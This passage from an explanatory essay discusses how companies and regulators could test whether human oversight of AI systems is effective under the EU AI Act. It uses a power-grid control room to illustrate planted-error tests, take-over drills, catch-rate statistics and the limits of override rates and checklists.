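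The objection is too strong if it means people can never oversee AI well. In the breast-screening studies described earlier, radiologists found more cancers with AI support, but wrong suggestions misled even very experienced ones. This evidence doesn't justify presuming that human oversight generally works or generally fails, so a company needs evidence about its own task and staff.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts much of the diagnosis. The EDPS (2025) calls many common assumptions about human oversight overly optimistic, including the assumptions that operators are able to do the task and have the right intentions. It proposes improving the conditions for oversight, for instance by giving reviewers enough time and fair, stable work. These measures would probably help, but giving reviewers enough time can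 be expensive, as the case of the operator with 72 seconds per proposal shows.

Corrêa and colleagues also recognise that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it, but they still see two reasons to keep a person involved. An AI system can't compensate a victim or be deterred by liability, so human oversight helps to identify someone who can. People can also show empathy, as when a teacher learns that a failing student has a learning disability. Both aims are reasonable, but the first closely fits Green's warning. Having someone to blame after an accident doesn't make the accident less likely, and Article 14 requires oversight that reduces risk.

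In a 2024 paper, Johann Laux proposes what he calls "institutionalised distrust", in which institutions expect overseers to fail sometimes and build in checks on them. The layers of oversight that he and Baum recommend follow the same idea. In the control room, the operator would watch individual actions, an engineer outside the shift would look for patterns in the mistakes, and someone else would check that the company was following the law and its own rules. The engineer's job would be easier than the operator's in some ways, because she could work without a countdown.

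Adding layers of oversight doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. Uber, for example, recorded videos of its test drivers but rarely reviewed them. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the AI Act for lacking provisions on oversight by organisations, so a company might formally meet its duties without such layers.

Green's remedy was also institutional. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that evidence supports the human oversight they propose. Before switching the software on, the grid company would therefore have to measure what share of bad proposals its operators catch, and leave it off if they catch only 30 percent.

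## How effective oversight could be tested

To follow Green's advice, the grid company has to decide what to measure before it switches the software on. It can easily record that an operator was at the screen, but her presence doesn't show that she reduces risk. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

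### Four conditions and how to observe them

Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that isn't connected to anything gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". A tester could check for this by refusing a harmless proposal and seeing whether the line stays connected. In the veto version, the tester should also try the button near the end of the countdown.

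Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The operator needs to know that Line C can now carry only 360 megawatts, but she doesn't need perfect knowledge. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) covers understanding a system's output and never mentions its input. The mistake about Line C is in the input, so a company that tested only whether she could read the proposal correctly would miss it.

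Self-control means that an operator can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take it away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The company can check for this loss by comparing results from different parts of a shift. If an operator catches 80 percent of errors in the first hour and 40 percent in the last, she probably has the knowledge but can't keep applying it.

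Fitting intentions are the hardest to observe. The overseer has to want to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. The company can look for evidence of this in how she acts when careful work puts her at a disadvantage. If she catches fewer errors after the company starts ranking operators by speed, the ranking is a likely cause. Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability may make overseers more attentive, but that overseers who have to file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs pass.

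On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for reducing the risk. So if the tests show that the operator lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to stop a bad proposal, the company has no good grounds to blame her when one gets through.

### A template for the control room

The company also has to establish who is supposed to oversee what. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for this, which they tried out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It starts with the task layer. For the approval version of the switching software, the entries might read:

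- **Task:** keep every line within its limit without cutting off customers.
- **AI system:** proposes switching actions, and relies on limits that people type in. Known weakness: it can't tell when a limit is out of date.
- **Human:** the operator, who approves or refuses each proposal.
- **Organisation:** maintenance crews report new limits to the shift log. Nobody has the job of copying them into the software.

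The oversight layer covers real-time oversight, the slower search for patterns (systemic oversight), and compliance oversight, which enforces laws, contracts and internal rules.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Operator on shift | Engineer outside the shift | Compliance officer |
| Oversight task | Stop proposals that would overload a line | Find recurring mistakes | Check that oversight meets legal and company rules |
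| Technology | Proposal screen and shift log | Records of past proposals, with a replay tool | Test results, training records and incident reports |
| Organisation | 72 seconds per proposal | One day a week | Reports to managers outside the control room |
| Monitor | Every proposal | A random sample each week, and every refusal | Every three months, and after any incident |
| Assess risk | Compare the limit on the screen with the log | Estimate how often a mistake will recur | Compare the share of errors caught with the company's target |
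| Decide | Approve, refuse or ask for help | Choose a repair | Decide whether the software may stay in use |
| Intervene | Refuse, or switch the software off | Correct the limits or connect the log | Order more staff, or suspend the software |

Filling in the form can expose problems before anyone runs a test. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. In the control room example, the form shows that no one is assigned to copy the limits, and that only 72 seconds are allowed for a check that takes 75. But a completed form only describes a plan, which may not work.

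Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims of oversight. In a handover, the operator takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. Error detection requires the operator to notice a bad output from a system that still seems to be working. Synergy requires the operator to reject bad outputs and accept good ones, ideally so that operator and system do better together than either would alone. An operator could be excellent at handovers and poor at error detection, so each aim needs a separate test.

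### Take-over drills and awareness questions

To test handovers, trainers can stop the software in a simulator at a moment the operator doesn't expect, and time how long she takes to deal with the overload. They should measure the time to her first correct action rather than her first reaction.

Line A disconnects after three minutes of overload, so every drill that takes longer is a failure, whatever the average. If 19 drills take two minutes and one takes ten, the operators lose the line once in 20 attempts, even though the average of 2.4 minutes is under the limit.

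A drill shows whether the operator recovered, but not how well she understood the grid beforehand. The SAGAT method described earlier would measure that in the simulator. On the live grid, a supervisor could phone her during a shift, ask one short question, such as which line has the least spare capacity, and record her answer and how long it took. She can still use her screens, so she can do well by knowing where to look, even if she doesn't remember the answer.

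A slow answer may mean that the overseer is busy or that she is unaware. The questions also have to vary, because a daily question about limits would remind her to check them.

### Planted errors

The company can test error detection by mixing wrong proposals with genuine ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the operator refuses. This is fairly safe in the approval version, because a test program can intercept a planted proposal after she approves it and before the software switches anything. In the veto version, the program would have to cancel the action when the countdown ends. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command in a permission prompt was a test of this kind.

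The choice of errors matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Each participant encountered correct code, code with a defect that the available checks missed, and code that visibly failed the checks. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and typed, their heart activity, and how they rated their own oversight.

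Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Asking operators whether they feel alert is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

The defect in the proposal to disconnect Line B is silent because the screen shows a safe-looking 95 percent. If the company planted only proposals that took a line to 106 percent on the screen, operators would probably catch nearly all of them, and the company would learn very little about their chances with Line C.

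The company also has to count false alarms because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes, someone who rejected everything would catch every error. *EduPanel* (2026) reports the rates of caught errors and false alarms for experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The researchers counted an error as caught if the expert gave the assessment a low agreement score. Experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors (51 percent of the false positives and 40 percent of the false negatives) and gave low scores to 10 percent of the correct assessments.

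A false-alarm rate of 10 percent would lead to many mistaken refusals in the control room. In a shift with 398 sound proposals and two wrong ones, an operator with the same rates would refuse about 40 sound proposals and, on average, catch fewer than one wrong one.

The experts' scores also differed from their actions. They changed 21 percent of their own ratings when the system was wrong and 17 percent when it was right. This isn't necessarily a failure, since an expert who spots a bad assessment may be right to keep her own rating. But an operator who doubts a proposal and approves it anyway has failed, so the company should score her actions rather than her opinions.

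An operator might also refuse a planted proposal for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, counts a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer names the actual fault. The same measure would suit human operators. One who refuses because Line C's limit is now 360 megawatts should score higher than one who refuses because she dislikes switching in the evening.

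When an overseer misses an error, the company should find out why. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, if nobody recorded a new limit in the shift log, giving the overseer more training won't help.

Results vary widely between settings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. These findings give good reason to doubt that an untested overseer catches nearly everything, but the grid company can't use them to estimate how many errors its own staff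 would catch.

Real errors would make the test more realistic, but they are harder to count than planted errors, whose number the company knows. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents and detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors that one group of agents made. The true shares could be lower, because the record can't include errors that nobody noticed.

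### What 60 catches would show

Suppose the company plants 60 errors and the operators catch them all. Their true miss rate could still be above zero. If they missed 5 percent of such errors in the long run, they would still catch 60 in a row about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95^60). To find the 95 percent upper bound, a statistician looks for the miss rate *p* at which a perfect result would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

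(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the company can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of tests gives this upper bound approximately. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 planted errors without a miss. One miss in 60 would raise the upper bound to about 7.7 percent. The same method applies to take-over drills, where 20 successes out of 20 are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 percent.

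This calculation assumes that each error has the same chance of being missed, whether or not the operator caught the others. That may be false if catching one error makes the operator more careful for a while. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that discovering an article the AI had made up "snapped me out of it". Errors planted shortly after a catch could therefore be too easy to spot.

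The bound also describes only the tested group as a whole. If six operators each catch ten errors out of ten, their average miss rate is probably below 5 percent, but the upper bound for any one of them is about 26 percent. The company would need many more tests to be sure that none of them is much worse than the rest.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Planting sixty outdated limits would show how well operators catch outdated limits, but not how well they would notice a faulty sensor. Tests also cannot include a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

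Finally, operators have to behave during the test as they normally do. If the company planted all 60 errors in one shift, 62 of the 400 or so proposals would be wrong instead of two, and the operator would soon notice. Planting two per shift would take 30 shifts and still double the usual error rate. Bainbridge's warning that artificial failures undermine trust applies here.

Even with few planted errors, operators who know about the test may check more carefully, refuse more sound proposals, or try to guess which proposals are fake. The company could tell staff that it plants errors without telling them when. The results would then show how operators work when they expect to be tested, which is fine if the company keeps testing. But if it tests for a month before an inspection and then stops, the results are little evidence of how operators will work over the following year.

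### Why the override rate says so little

An override rate does not show whether an operator catches errors, but companies may be tempted to use override records in place of a test because they take little effort to keep. Suppose two operators each receive 400 proposals, two of them wrong. If one refuses only the two wrong proposals and the other refuses only two sound ones, both have an override rate of 0.5 percent.

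A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to tell whether statements were deceptive, using a model's predictions. The better model was right 90 percent of the time, but people guided by it were right only 76 percent of the time because they rejected its judgments too often. People are known to be poor at detecting lies, whereas a grid operator with a shift log has information that the software lacks, so her overrides may be much more useful.

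The record is informative only if someone later establishes which proposals were wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. It counts only cases where they had first reached a different answer, which excludes people who already agreed with the machine. A grid company could use the same method by asking operators to write down their own plan for a small sample of overloads before they see the proposal.

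To test for synergy, the company could also take a set of past overloads and compare the results of the software alone, the operators alone, and both together. It should count overloads that nobody relieved as well as those that somebody caused, because otherwise an operator who refuses everything will look safe. An overseer who catches a small share of the errors may still add a lot if nothing else would catch them. In the X-ray experiments, the agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

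### Checklists and outcome tests

Regulators face the same choice between easily kept records and resource-intensive tests. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum contrast checklists with empirical tests of how well overseers perform. Their sample checklist covers whether someone has warned the overseer about her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

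The approval version could pass all three items even if its operators caught only 30 percent of the errors. An outcome test would reveal the low catch rate, but it needs people who can design experiments, and its results may not apply to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies would find the testing especially hard to afford.

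Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining a checklist with an empirical test, which would be used where the checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to use the checklist only to reject systems. An inspector doesn't need an experiment to reject software that has no way to refuse a proposal, but software with a refuse button should still have to pass an empirical test.

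Even a perfect measurement of oversight would not settle how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately set no threshold. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues record a working group's view that any such threshold requires a normative judgment. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, companies could defend almost any arrangement as compliant, especially if they write the justification afterwards.

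A test that only requires operators to catch a minimum share of errors would not account for how often the software is wrong. Suppose one product makes two errors per shift and its operators catch 95 percent of them, so 0.1 errors per shift get through. Another product makes one error in 10,000 proposals, or 0.04 per shift, and its operators catch none. The second product is safer, even though its human oversight is useless.

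A regulator could instead set a limit on the errors that get through, or on the harm they do. The second product would then pass even with no effective overseer, which is hard to reconcile with Article 14's requirement of effective oversight. A workable standard would probably need both a limit on harm and a minimum catch rate. The company would have to measure the catch rate with planted errors, because the better product makes a real one only about once in 25 shifts.
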